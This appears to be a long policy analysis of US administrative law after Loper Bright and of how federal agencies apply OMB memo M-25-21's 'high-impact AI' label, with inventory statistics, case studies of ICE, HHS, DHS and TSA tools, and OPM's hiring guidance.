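*One Hundred Fifty Cases Per Year* (Strauss, 1987) defends *Chevron* as a way to keep federal law uniform, an argument that does not depend on agencies' expertise. The Supreme Court reviewed about one in ten appeals court decisions in 1924, but only about one in 180 in its 1984 term. In practice, the regional appeals courts, called circuits, therefore had the final word on most federal law, and people in Maine and Florida could live for years under different readings of the same statute. An agency works across the whole country and can settle on one reading. By telling the circuits to accept agencies' reasonable readings, the Court made it more likely that a statute would mean the same thing everywhere.

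Strauss explained this with geometry. Suppose the possible meanings of a sentence lie along a line. If each circuit looks for the exact meaning, each picks a point, and the agency's reading can match only one of them. If each circuit instead marks the range it considers reasonable, the ranges may overlap, and the agency's reading can fall inside all of them.

Rakoff (2015) observed that nothing in the *Chevron* opinion hints at this argument, so the argument describes an effect of the decision, not the justices' stated reason for it. In *Loper Bright*, the Court rejected uniformity as a reason for deference because, as the Cato Institute reports, a uniform reading has little value if it is wrong. One of Strauss's own examples illustrates this. In the early 1980s, the Department of Health and Human Services cut off disability benefits without evidence that people's health had improved. Several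 circuits ruled against it, but it refused to follow them in other cases, partly because Congress had told it to run the program the same way nationwide. In 1984, Congress sided with the courts on the benefits question, but by then people across the country had wrongly lost benefits under the department's uniform rule.

Most of the data on *Loper Bright*'s effects cover how often agencies win rather than whether federal law has become less uniform. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 decisions from the first 14 months after the ruling and found that judges accepted the agency's reading in 52, or 57 percent. Under *Chevron*, the figure was 77 percent, according to *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017). *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) found that lower courts struck down almost 84 percent of the new rules they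 reviewed in the first six months, a much harsher result. However, a Justice Department lawyer said that agencies' win rates had been fairly consistent, according to Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*.

These figures measure different things. Challengers choose which rules to attack and often where to sue, and agencies wrote most of the challenged rules while *Chevron* was in force. Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors regulation, but their critics do not dispute the direction of the change. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) treats the drop as a sign that judges are doing their job again.

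A lower win rate should also mean more disagreement between courts. If three circuits review the same agency reading and each independently upholds it with probability *p*, the chance that all three agree is *p*³ + (1 − *p*)³. That is about 47 percent when *p* is 77 percent, but only about 26 percent when *p* is 57 percent. Real courts read one another's opinions, and some agency readings are obviously right or wrong, so the true rates of agreement must be higher. But the direction of the effect supports Strauss, and Barnett and Walker made a similar argument from their own data in *Chevron and Stare Decisis*.

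Circuits have diverged on how much weight *Skidmore* gives an agency's view, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025). The Supreme Court said that *Loper Bright* does not reopen past decisions that relied on *Chevron*, but it is unclear how far this protects the circuits' own precedents. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Fifth Circuit and the D.C. Circuit have declined to give their precedents this extra protection, while five other circuits have given it to varying degrees.

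*Loper Bright* makes the law more consistent over time. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could replace one reasonable reading of a statute with another. Now a reading that a court has declared the best one stays in place until a higher court or Congress changes it.

Strauss's argument depends on each statute having one agency in charge. Under M-25-21, dozens of agencies each apply the definition of high-impact AI to themselves. If a court ever deferred to each agency's reading of the memorandum, it would make every difference between those readings official. Judges avoided that result with statutes shared by many agencies.

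### Older statutes and new technology

Regulators often have to apply old statutes to private firms' AI, and *Loper Bright* makes some of these efforts riskier than others. Agencies are safest when the statute's language is broad. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair" business practices, and a court might well find that Congress meant to let the commission decide what is unfair. In Goodwin and Holm's sample, agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which judges found that a statute gave the agency discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which judges thought the statutory language was clear.

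Medical software is a harder case. In 2016, Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a medical device. The excluded software must let doctors review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not "rely primarily" on those recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration read this exclusion narrowly in 2022 and eased its position in January 2026. Under *Chevron*, a court might have accepted either reading. Now, a company that thinks the agency is regulating too much can ask a judge to decide the best reading. Patients harmed by unregulated software could in principle argue that the agency is regulating too little, because an agency gets no more deference when it claims less authority than when it claims more.

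Congress's phrase "rely primarily" is close in meaning to OMB's "principal basis." Both concern whether a person or a machine is really making the decision. A judge can settle what "rely primarily" means for a hospital's software if someone brings the right case, but a federal agency decides what "principal basis" means for its own fraud detector unless someone above it intervenes.

### Why courts mostly cannot reach M-25-21

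M-25-21 is neither a statute nor a regulation, so neither *Loper Bright* nor *Kisor* governs how agencies read it. Metzger and Stack (2017), in *Internal Administrative Law*, classify documents like this as internal administrative law, meaning the directives, guidance and management structures that control officials' discretion. They argue that such rules should count as law even when courts do not enforce them, because officials treat them as binding and because they make decisions more consistent and require officials to give reasons.

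The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how agencies make rules and when people can sue them. It exempts several kinds of rule from notice and comment, including policy statements and rules on agency management or procedure. OMB could therefore issue M-25-21 without asking for comments, although it had published its 2024 memorandum in draft. Being exempt from notice and comment does not protect an agency from lawsuits.

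Other parts of the Act make suing difficult. A person can generally challenge only "final" agency action that harms them, and a decision that a tool is not high-impact probably doesn't qualify, since it does not itself deny anyone a job or a benefit. Courts also will not review decisions that Congress left to an agency's discretion without any legal standard to apply.

An agency's own internal rules can supply that missing standard. In *Clifford v. Peña* (1996), one of Metzger and Stack's examples, labor unions challenged a waiver that let a shipping company use foreign-built ships flying foreign flags. The statute was too vague for a court to apply, but the Maritime Administration had published factors for deciding on waivers, and the court used those. M-25-21's two permitted grounds for a waiver could serve the same purpose.

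OMB tried to prevent this kind of suit with a disclaimer that the memorandum creates no rights for the public. Agencies have added similar disclaimers to guidance since the early 1990s, and Metzger and Stack note that some courts have ignored them when a document was binding in practice. OMB also asked that the rest of M-25-21 stay in force if a court blocks one part, so it evidently considered a lawsuit possible. That provision would matter most if someone, such as a vendor, challenged the memorandum, and it would not help an applicant who wanted a court to enforce it.

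#### The *Accardi* principle

A person who wants an agency to follow its own rules can cite *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, claimed that the Attorney General had put his name on a list of "unsavory characters" before the Board of Immigration Appeals considered his case. Regulations required the Board to use its own judgment. The Supreme Court held that the Attorney General could not dictate the Board's decision while those regulations were in force, and that Accardi deserved a chance to prove his claim.

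*Accardi* clearly covers regulations, but the Supreme Court's decisions on internal manuals are mixed. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs relied on an unpublished eligibility rule to deny benefits to a man who lived outside a reservation, although its own manual required it to publish such rules. The Court ruled against the Bureau, partly for that reason, and wrote that agencies must follow their own procedures when individuals' rights are affected. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents recorded conversations without the approvals their manual required, but the Court refused to exclude the recordings from evidence. It preferred to tolerate occasional mistakes rather than discourage agencies from writing such rules at all. Lower courts have since enforced some internal manuals, mostly where the rules protected individuals.

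The safeguard in M-25-21 that best fits *Ruiz* is the right to human review and a chance to appeal, because it exists for the person affected. But an agency has to offer it only "when appropriate," which leaves a judge little to enforce. The duty to report waivers to OMB looks more like the filing requirements in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), which the Court declined to enforce because they were meant to inform the agency, not to protect the parties. Another obstacle is that *Accardi* concerns an agency's own rules, while M-25-21 is OMB's. A plaintiff might do better with a policy in which the agency adopted the safeguards as its own, unless that policy also has a disclaimer.

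Appeals courts reached conflicting decisions on an older OMB directive, Circular A-76, which told agencies to compare costs before replacing their own staff with contractors. The circular stated that it gave nobody a basis for challenging an agency's action. In *Diebold v. United States* (1991), one court still let civilian Army workers contest the loss of their jobs to a contractor, although another had turned away a similar suit in 1982. Procurement statutes and regulations supported the workers' case. Someone suing under M-25-21 would have less to rely on, because Congress required the memorandum but did not write the safeguards.

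Courts are more willing to intervene when an OMB memorandum itself causes the harm. In January 2025, OMB told agencies to pause a wide range of grants and loans. Nonprofit groups sued, and a federal judge in Washington blocked the pause the following month. Those groups were trying to stop an action that was about to cost them money, while a person relying on M-25-21 would be asking a court to make an agency do more testing or hear an appeal. No court appears to have ruled on whether a member of the public can enforce M-25-21 or its 2024 predecessor.

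*Loper Bright* could matter in a challenge to M-25-21. The AI in Government Act requires OMB's memorandum to identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects, and a challenger could argue that OMB fell short when it dropped the requirement to test for differences between demographic groups. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what the Act requires without deferring to OMB. But the challenger would first have to show a concrete injury, and OMB could answer that "best practices" need not be mandatory and that agencies must still address discrimination in their impact assessments.

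#### Suing over the decision itself

People harmed by an AI system are usually better off challenging the decision than the lack of a safeguard. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho over the software that set their Medicaid budgets. The judge did not need a rule about AI to find the tool so unreliable that its use violated their constitutional right to due process. Unions that sued in 2025 over the State Department's use of AI to search foreigners' social media posts likewise relied on the First Amendment and the Administrative Procedure Act.

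M-25-21 could still help such plaintiffs. Metzger and Stack note that a court can find a decision arbitrary because the agency departed from its own guidance without a good reason. A benefits office that skipped the required testing and could not explain why would struggle to defend its fraud detector. But the person would have to know that AI was involved, and in 2025 OMB dropped the duty to tell people. A rejected applicant for a federal job faces another obstacle, because Congress sends most federal employment disputes to administrative bodies before any court.

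#### Would more lawsuits help?

Metzger and Stack give a reason for Congress to be cautious about letting people sue under M-25-21. If courts enforce internal rules only when they are clear and mandatory, agencies have an incentive to make them vague. Staff then work out among themselves what the vague rule means, and the public never sees the standard they apply. A court may even strike down a directive because it binds staff. When the Obama administration issued immigration enforcement priorities by memorandum, an appeals court held that they left officials too little discretion and should have gone through notice and comment.

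Metzger and Stack admit that the effect is hard to trace, and M-25-21 is not a clear example of it. OMB said the memo gives the public no rights, yet wrote "where feasible" or "when appropriate" into four of the seven practices, so it was vague even without a threat of lawsuits. It may have added these qualifiers because agencies' work varies or to speed up adoption. Metzger and Stack's argument is stronger against letting people sue over every internal rule than against a narrow right to sue over a few duties that are easy to check, such as publishing a waiver.

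Currently, only people inside government can correct an agency's misreading of M-25-21. A Chief AI Officer can reverse a colleague's classification, the head of the agency can overrule the officer, and OMB can overrule both or revise the memo. Auditors and inspectors general can report a misreading but cannot reverse it.

### One interpreter for the executive branch

In February 2025, President Trump tried to centralize legal interpretation within the executive branch. Executive Order 14215 states that the President and the Attorney General provide "authoritative interpretations of law for the executive branch." No employee may advance a different interpretation as the position of the United States in regulations, guidance or court unless the President or the Attorney General allows it. The order also requires independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which have traditionally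 had some distance from the White House, to send their significant regulations there for review.

Part of this was already normal practice. Most agencies treated opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding, and a 1979 order had told departments to bring their legal disputes with each other to the Attorney General. The main change was for agencies that used to take their own positions. In 2017, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told a federal appeals court that Title VII protects gay workers, while the Justice Department told the same court that it does not. Executive Order 14215 would rule out such a public disagreement, and in this case it would have kept the commission from arguing for the conclusion the Supreme Court reached in 2020.

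For statutes, the order could produce some of the uniformity that Strauss attributed to *Chevron*, even for laws that many agencies share, where courts never gave much deference. But it does not bind judges. After *Loper Bright*, an Attorney General's reading has only the weight that *Skidmore* gives it, which falls if the reading contradicts earlier positions or lacks an expert agency's reasoning. The circuits can therefore still disagree even when the whole executive branch agrees. The order is also hard to challenge directly. In June 2025, a federal judge dismissed a suit in which Democratic Party committees argued that the order threatened the independence of the Federal Election Commission. The judge found that they had not shown a concrete and imminent injury.

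The order would do less for M-25-21, because OMB wrote the memorandum and can already clarify "principal basis" for every agency. OPM's advice already offers one reading for hiring, but even with a single definition, agencies would still judge the facts. Two departments could agree that a score is a principal basis when staff nearly always follow it, but report very different rates at which their own staff do so. A central reading could also be lax, which would weaken the protection at every agency at once.

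The Attorney General also tends to consider only the questions that someone asks, and an agency that benefits from an unclear phrase has no reason to request a ruling on it. Two agencies that classify the same software differently have no legal dispute with each other, because neither is responsible for the other's applicants.

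## Deciding which AI uses count as high-impact

Courts seldom rule on M-25-21, so the best evidence of what "high-impact" means is how agencies apply the label to their own tools. Most disputes are about whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision, a phrase that OMB does not define. Agencies rarely argue about whether the decision has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect," or whether that effect falls on one of the interests that OMB lists. Any one of the four kinds of effect is enough, so a decision that binds nobody can still count if its effect is significant, and few officials would deny that an arrest or a refused visa has a significant effect.

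### What "a principal basis" could mean

A decision can have more than one principal basis. A caseworker who refuses a loan because of a low software score and two missed payments has relied on both. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's 2024 inventory on a law and policy site, argues that "a principal basis" therefore covers any important factor, even if it is not the main one. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study of three years of inventories, gives the test as "the principal basis," a stricter reading that would leave room for only one.

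The word "output" also lets agencies choose how many of an AI's effects to consider. OMB tells them to evaluate the AI's "specific output," and its requirements apply only to the functions that rely on AI, not to the whole computer system around them. A program that reads arrest records and lists addresses seems minor if the agency considers only the list, but more serious if it also considers which homes officers then visit.

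Two of OMB's statements about human involvement seem to conflict. In the main text, OMB wrote that a tool can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight." In a footnote to the preceding sentence, it wrote that AI can be part of a decision process in a high-impact category without meeting the definition if its output is not a principal basis for the decision.

The two statements are compatible if the test is the official's reasoning rather than the official's signature. Software that a caseworker follows after only a glance is still a principal basis for a decision, while software that only helps the caseworker find the right pages of the file probably isn't. But on this reading, the label depends on how staff behave, which a manager may not know when filling in the form before launch. An unchanged tool could also become high-impact later because the caseload doubled and staff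 stopped reading the files.

Elsewhere in M-25-21, OMB recognized that AI can do harm without being a principal basis for a decision. It wrote that risks arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, or when nobody notices a decision, as when software silently declines to act. Agencies still do not have to apply the seven minimum practices to those risks if the tool falls outside the definition of high-impact AI.

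Read literally, the presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision, so the fifteen presumed categories settle few cases in advance. Most agencies seem to read it more loosely. They presume that a tool in a listed category is high-impact, then rebut the presumption by arguing that the tool is not a principal basis for a decision. Many tools end up classified the same way under either reading, but the agencies' approach leaves a record.

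Agencies may leave little record of these decisions. OMB does not say what the written notice to the Chief AI Officer must contain, and the agency does not need the officer's agreement. In FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the justifications agencies publish are "only two sentences long." An agency that considers a tool outside the listed categories does not have to send a notice.

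### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and labeled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The table's counts come from *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register that AI Analytics rebuilt from OMB's data file. The last column shows the share of uses each agency labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, under the older rules.

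| Agency | Uses reported, 2025 | High-impact | Share, 2025 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% | 63% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% | 52% |
| Homeland Security (DHS) | 238 | 55 | 23% | 19% |
| Social Security Administration | 33 | 9 | 27% | 39% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% | 4% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% | 0% |
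| All agencies | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% | 16.5% |

These counts match the percentages that FedScoop reported from the agencies' own inventories. Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 86 percent of all high-impact uses, the same share as in 2024, so the change of administration barely altered where agencies find risk.

The 12.3 percent figure probably understates the true share, because some agencies left the question blank. The Commerce Department and General Services Administration inventories did not include the category. AI Analytics warns that searching the data file for "high-impact" will also pick up 110 uses labeled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact." Government Executive counts 56 agencies in the inventory, while Brookings and AI Analytics count 41.

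#### Two totals for 2024

Press reports disagree about how fast federal AI use grew because they start from different OMB totals for 2024. Government Executive reports growth of 105 percent from 1,757 uses, while Brookings reports 69 percent from 2,133. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) counted 1,757 uses from 37 agencies on December 17, 2024, the day after submissions were due. By January 23, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) included four more agencies, whose 376 uses account for the difference: Justice (240), Transportation (66), Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16).

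The January total, which includes late submissions, is the right one to compare with 2025. The choice of total affects both the growth rate and the change in the share of uses that agencies labeled as affecting rights or safety. That share was 12.9 percent in the December figures and 16.5 percent in the January figures, and all 124 of the late submissions with that label came from Justice. The share hardly changed in 2025 if measured from the December figure, but fell by about a quarter if measured from the January one.

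NASA caused part of that fall. It reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, mainly because it began to include previously omitted research projects, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the share still drops from 16.6 percent to 13.9 percent, so NASA's new reporting explains about a third of the decline and other agencies account for the rest. Justice, for example, reported 74 more uses than in 2024 but 10 fewer risky ones.

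### How much the agencies' missions explain

Agencies with different jobs can be expected to report different shares of their AI uses as high-impact. Veterans Affairs treats patients, and the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact include diagnosis and treatment. Justice and Homeland Security investigate and arrest people, and law enforcement is one of OMB's most detailed categories. NASA said that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI in research.

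Comparing agencies on similar work provides a partial check. Homeland Security labels a smaller share of its uses high-impact than Justice does, but it also does many things besides law enforcement. Brookings counts 86 law enforcement uses at Homeland Security and 170 at Justice. Of the Homeland Security uses, 35 are high-impact, or 41 percent, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). AI Analytics counts 285 law enforcement uses across the government, 130 of them high-impact. That leaves 95 high-impact uses outside Homeland Security. Agencies other than these two have only 29 law enforcement uses in total, so between 66 and 95 of Justice's 170 uses must be high-impact, or 39 to 56 percent.

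For law enforcement uses alone, then, the two departments may apply the high-impact label at similar rates, and their different missions could explain much of the gap in their overall figures. The calculation is rough because Nextgov's count comes from the inventory Homeland Security posted in January 2026, while the other counts come from OMB's later file. Even if the rates are similar, both departments could be applying the label too narrowly.

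HHS's mission explains its figure less well. The department mostly pays for, regulates and studies health care, so one would expect its AI to make fewer decisions about individual patients than a hospital's does. Brookings classifies 89 HHS uses as health and medical, compared with 166 at Veterans Affairs. But HHS labeled only two of its 447 uses high-impact, and neither is for treating patients. One would verify the identity of adults who apply to sponsor an unaccompanied migrant child. The other is for eligibility checks at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid. If HHS had labeled one in ten of its health and medical uses high-impact, it would have had about nine. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventories, told FedScoop that OMB's reference to human health and safety gave HHS a category "built for them."

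The two departments also seem to read the definition differently. Veterans Affairs counts a tool that summarizes clinical data and a call-center voice bot as high-impact, while HHS decided that tools that extract facts from reports about migrant children are not. A clinical summary might well matter more to a patient's treatment than an extracted fact matters to a child's case, but it is hard to see why a call-center bot would matter more than the HHS tools.

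### How often agencies rebut the presumption

An agency's downgrade rate is the share of its potentially high-impact uses that it decided were not high-impact. In January 2026, Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Its downgrade rate was 46 of 97, or 47 percent. HHS listed 2 uses as high-impact and downgraded 13, a rate of 87 percent. Across the government, agencies listed 445 as high-impact and downgraded 110, a rate of 20 percent. Without Homeland Security and HHS, the rate is about 12 percent.

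These rates should be read cautiously. Homeland Security's rate covers only active uses, while the HHS count includes tools it has not deployed. Some high-impact uses may meet the general definition without falling in a presumed category, which would make the rate look lower than it should. The HHS numbers are also small enough that deciding three cases differently would have cut its rate to 67 percent. A high rate does not prove gaming, because the presumed categories are broad.

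An agency can also keep its downgrade rate low by not recording a tool as presumed high-impact. HHS plans to use generative AI to read essays from applicants for nursing and health service scholarships and give them initial scores. The department listed this project as affecting rights or safety in 2024. In 2025 it listed the project as neither high-impact nor presumed to be, so the downgrade rate omits a tool that could influence who gets a scholarship.

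Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name to look for changes. Of the matched uses that agencies had labeled as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 (15 percent) lost it. The 32 include nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, some of which triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained a high-impact label, including some for health care billing and diagnosis.

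A rate of 15 percent suggests that most uses kept their labels under the new definition. But the 207 matched uses are only 59 percent of the 351 that agencies labeled in 2024. Agencies may have ended or renamed the others. Some agencies did not maintain the permanent identifiers that would show which happened, and OMB lets agencies remove the identifiers from their public files.

### Hard cases

#### The lead tool at Immigration and Customs Enforcement

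Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, uses a Palantir product called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, or ELITE. It uses large language models to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants, and officers use the addresses to find people they want to deport. Homeland Security presumed the tool was high-impact, then decided it was not.

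DHS gave its reasons in the tool's inventory entry, *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. It wrote that the outputs are "limited to normalized address data," that officers check them before acting, and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. Yet the same entry describes the outputs as "enriched leads" that officers review to decide which ones to act on. A lead is a person to look for, which is closer to a decision about an individual than an address in a standard format. DHS also concluded that the AI is not "a primary basis" for enforcement, which is a stricter test than OMB's.

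Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain*, a critical article in the trade press, describes a broader system that shows officers possible targets on a map and lets them draw a line around a neighborhood to get a list of people there. Each address has a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the person is to be there now, which officers use to decide whether to visit.

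Both descriptions could be accurate. The inventory entry covers the language models, and the scores may come from ordinary statistics or human-written rules, which OMB does not count as AI. The classification then depends on what the department counts as part of the tool. The department's reasoning is plausible for the decision to arrest someone, since officers need legal grounds that an address does not supply, but it is much weaker for the decision about where to go. If a model extracts the wrong address, officers may confront people who have nothing to do with the case unless they first check it against the warrant.

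This use of the phrase predates M-25-21. According to Just Security, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) at first presumed in its 2024 inventory that all its immigration uses of AI affected rights, then removed that label from many of them by reading "a principal basis" strictly. For example, it excluded a border system that distinguishes people from animals and vehicles, on the grounds that an agent reviews each detection, although the purpose of a detection is to send agents to find someone. DHS did at least publish a post in December 2024 explaining how it reviewed presumed uses (DHS, 2024).

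#### Data on separated families at HHS

A court settlement limits Customs and Border Protection's separations of migrant children from their parents. When the agency does separate a child from a parent, the settlement requires it to send certain facts about the parent to the HHS office that cares for the child. These reports arrive as free text, sometimes with facts missing, and staff used to track them inconsistently by hand. A Palantir system now extracts the facts and checks whether each report is complete, so staff can ask for whatever is missing.

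HHS listed the system as safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it kept the system but ruled it not high-impact, because the system only extracts key facts and its outputs are not a principal basis for decisions. That reasoning sounds plausible, and the system is probably better than the manual tracking it replaced, but human review does not catch every error. If the software wrongly marks a report as complete, nobody asks for the missing information, and no official sees anything to review. This closely fits OMB's warning about software that silently declines to act.

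The same office had another tool in 2024, intended to sort through a backlog of reports about the safety of children it had released and recommend which ones staff should read first. The 2025 inventory has a similar entry, which HHS also ruled not high-impact, but it doesn't mention recommending priorities. The entries have different titles, and FedScoop could not establish whether they describe the same tool. If they do, and HHS removed that function, the downgrade reflects a real reduction in risk. If HHS only rewrote the description, the children face the same risk with fewer safeguards.

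#### Reclassification at the deadline

As the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices arrived, a few agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their tools. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Energy Department had removed it from both of its deployed high-impact uses. These were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a companion tool for building custom versions of it, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI system for managing records.

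The new labels may well be right. Office assistants and records software are very different from tools used in diagnosis or arrest, and labeling them high-impact would waste reviewers' time. A contractor operates the Oak Ridge laboratory for the government, so M-25-21 may not have required the label there at all. But the agencies had published the high-impact labels only a few months earlier, and the change removed the duty to complete the safeguards. The Energy Department did not answer FedScoop's questions, and without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies were correcting a mistake or avoiding a deadline.

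Copilot also shows a limit of labeling by product, because staff can use it to draft a meeting agenda or to summarize an employee's disciplinary record. A single label for the product will be wrong for some uses, so an agency has to look at what its staff do with it.

#### A downgrade and an upgrade at Homeland Security

In Homeland Security's updated AI inventory, posted in July 2026, Customs and Border Protection changed the label on "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" from high-impact to presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The agency gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this possibly the most troubling entry in the update, because the agency had done the work and then removed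 the evidence.

M-25-21 requires an agency to publish a summary and justification whenever it decides that such a use is not high-impact, and Customs broke this rule by publishing neither. Customs probably broke no rule by clearing its answers about safeguards, because OMB asks for them only for deployed uses that the agency considers high-impact. An agency can therefore clear them as soon as it changes the label, which leaves the public with the least information about a tool when it most needs to know whether the change was justified. OMB could fix this by requiring agencies to keep the old answers in the file.

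Homeland Security did explain why it downgraded another system, a database of visa applicants that immigration officers search with facial recognition to detect fraud. It wrote that the database is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for any decision. Because the department gave a reason, readers who disagree can challenge it.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) reclassified a screening tool called "Answer Engine" from not high-impact to high-impact and described its safeguards. This was the only upgrade in the update. Bowman said that it "shows that this reclassification process can work," and it is the clearest case of a department's review giving the public more protection. However, TSA did not explain the change, and it marked the appeal process as not applicable, although Bowman thinks the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

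### OPM's test for hiring

OPM's August 2026 memo is the most detailed official attempt to explain "a principal basis." Under the memo, hiring tools are generally not high-impact when an official independently reviews the application. To reconcile this view with OMB's statement on human oversight, OPM wrote that oversight alone does not exempt a tool, but that an official's independent review supplies the justification for the decision.

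OPM calls the test "functional, not formal," meaning an agency should look at how decisions really happen. OPM applies the test to common hiring tasks.

| Task for the AI | When OPM considers it not high-impact | When OPM considers it high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job descriptions and interview questions | Officials review and revise the draft, and validate the criteria before using them | Officials adopt the draft without substantive, documented review |
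| Checking résumés against minimum qualifications | An official reviews the whole application and justifies the decision from it | Officials approve the AI's results without reviewing the application |
| Recommending whom to reject or refer | The official records an independent conclusion that cites the application | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scoring or ranking candidates | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the candidate's answers | Nobody can trace the score, even if an official certifies it |

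Under the OPM memo, a tool that produces a score nobody can trace is high-impact even if a person signs off on the result. OPM tells agencies to take particular care with decisions that remove an applicant. Even when a tool is not high-impact, agencies must check that it applies veterans' preference correctly and works for applicants with disabilities, and they must let applicants ask for reconsideration.

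But many of these conditions are not binding on their own. OPM wrote in a footnote that it does not intend to impose any requirement stricter than those in M-25-21. An agency that ignores OPM's advice on tracing scores therefore breaks M-25-21 only if the tool is a principal basis, which the agency decides. OPM also supplies model wording for the determination, with a blank for the facts and a box to tick. This could improve the two-sentence justifications that Anex-Ries criticized, because agencies using it would describe the specific steps in the workflow. It could also make it easier to write a justification for a tool that does not deserve one.

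#### Are agencies too cautious?

In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argues that agencies have been too cautious because their incentives are wrong. An HR employee who tries a new tool may be accused of misusing AI, while others benefit from faster hiring. Many people therefore do nothing, which hurts applicants who are waiting, managers with vacancies and taxpayers. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

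This is the opposite of the worry that agencies will neglect safeguards to get the tools they want, and both could be true in different offices. A personnel office that fears complaints may overuse the label, while an enforcement agency with a large AI budget may avoid it. Starr relies on what OPM heard from agencies, which shows that some officials felt constrained but not that the label caused the delays. OPM reminds agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit a tool. Too much caution adds time for testing and review, but OPM does not estimate how much.

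Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clear instructions but called its treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example" of a problem. He told FedScoop that a tool that assesses and summarizes candidates and makes recommendations will logically have a large effect on who gets the job, yet agencies could use it without following the minimum practices. He added that the high-impact label simply means applying sensible safeguards with such a tool.

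In January 2026, ICE began using an OpenAI model to review résumés and score candidates. It labeled the tool high-impact but had not finished the testing or the impact assessment. By July it had retired the tool. NBC News had reported that an error in an ICE résumé-screening tool sent recruits to offices without training, though it is unclear whether this was the same tool. Under OPM's later advice, ICE might have concluded that the tool needed none of the seven practices if officials independently reviewed each application.

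### Whether reviewers really review

OPM's argument depends on officials reaching their own conclusions, but the time savings it promises make this harder. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, for a total of 50 hours. With AI summaries, the official spends two minutes on each and finishes in 10 hours. Most of the 40 hours saved would have been spent on the reading that is supposed to make the decision independent. Software can legitimately save time by pointing to the relevant lines of a résumé, as Starr suggests, but an official who reads only those lines will miss whatever the software missed.

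OPM's conditions imply that officials will rely on the AI. OPM asks agencies to sample results for accuracy "sufficient to support the official's reliance" on them. If the official relied only on the application, the AI's accuracy would matter much less.

Just Security describes the human tendency to defer to automated outputs as well documented, but gives no figures for federal officials. Agencies could collect them by recording how often staff depart from a tool's recommendations, though a low rate could mean either that the tool is good or that nobody is checking. If a tool recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 50, a careful official would overturn about 50 recommendations and agree with 95 percent. An official who overturns only 5 agrees with 99.5 percent and turns away at least 45 qualified people. To tell the careful official from the careless one, an agency needs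 to know how often the tool is wrong. It could have a second official decide a sample of cases without seeing the AI's output, or insert some recommendations that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

OMB's 2025 reporting guidance has no question about how often staff depart from a tool's output. M-25-21 requires agencies to keep monitoring a tool after launch only if it is high-impact. If an agency exempts a tool because people review its output, the memo does not require the agency to check whether they do. OPM's model wording for hiring does tell agencies to revisit a determination if tests or audits show that the review is not working, but it does not require them to run any.

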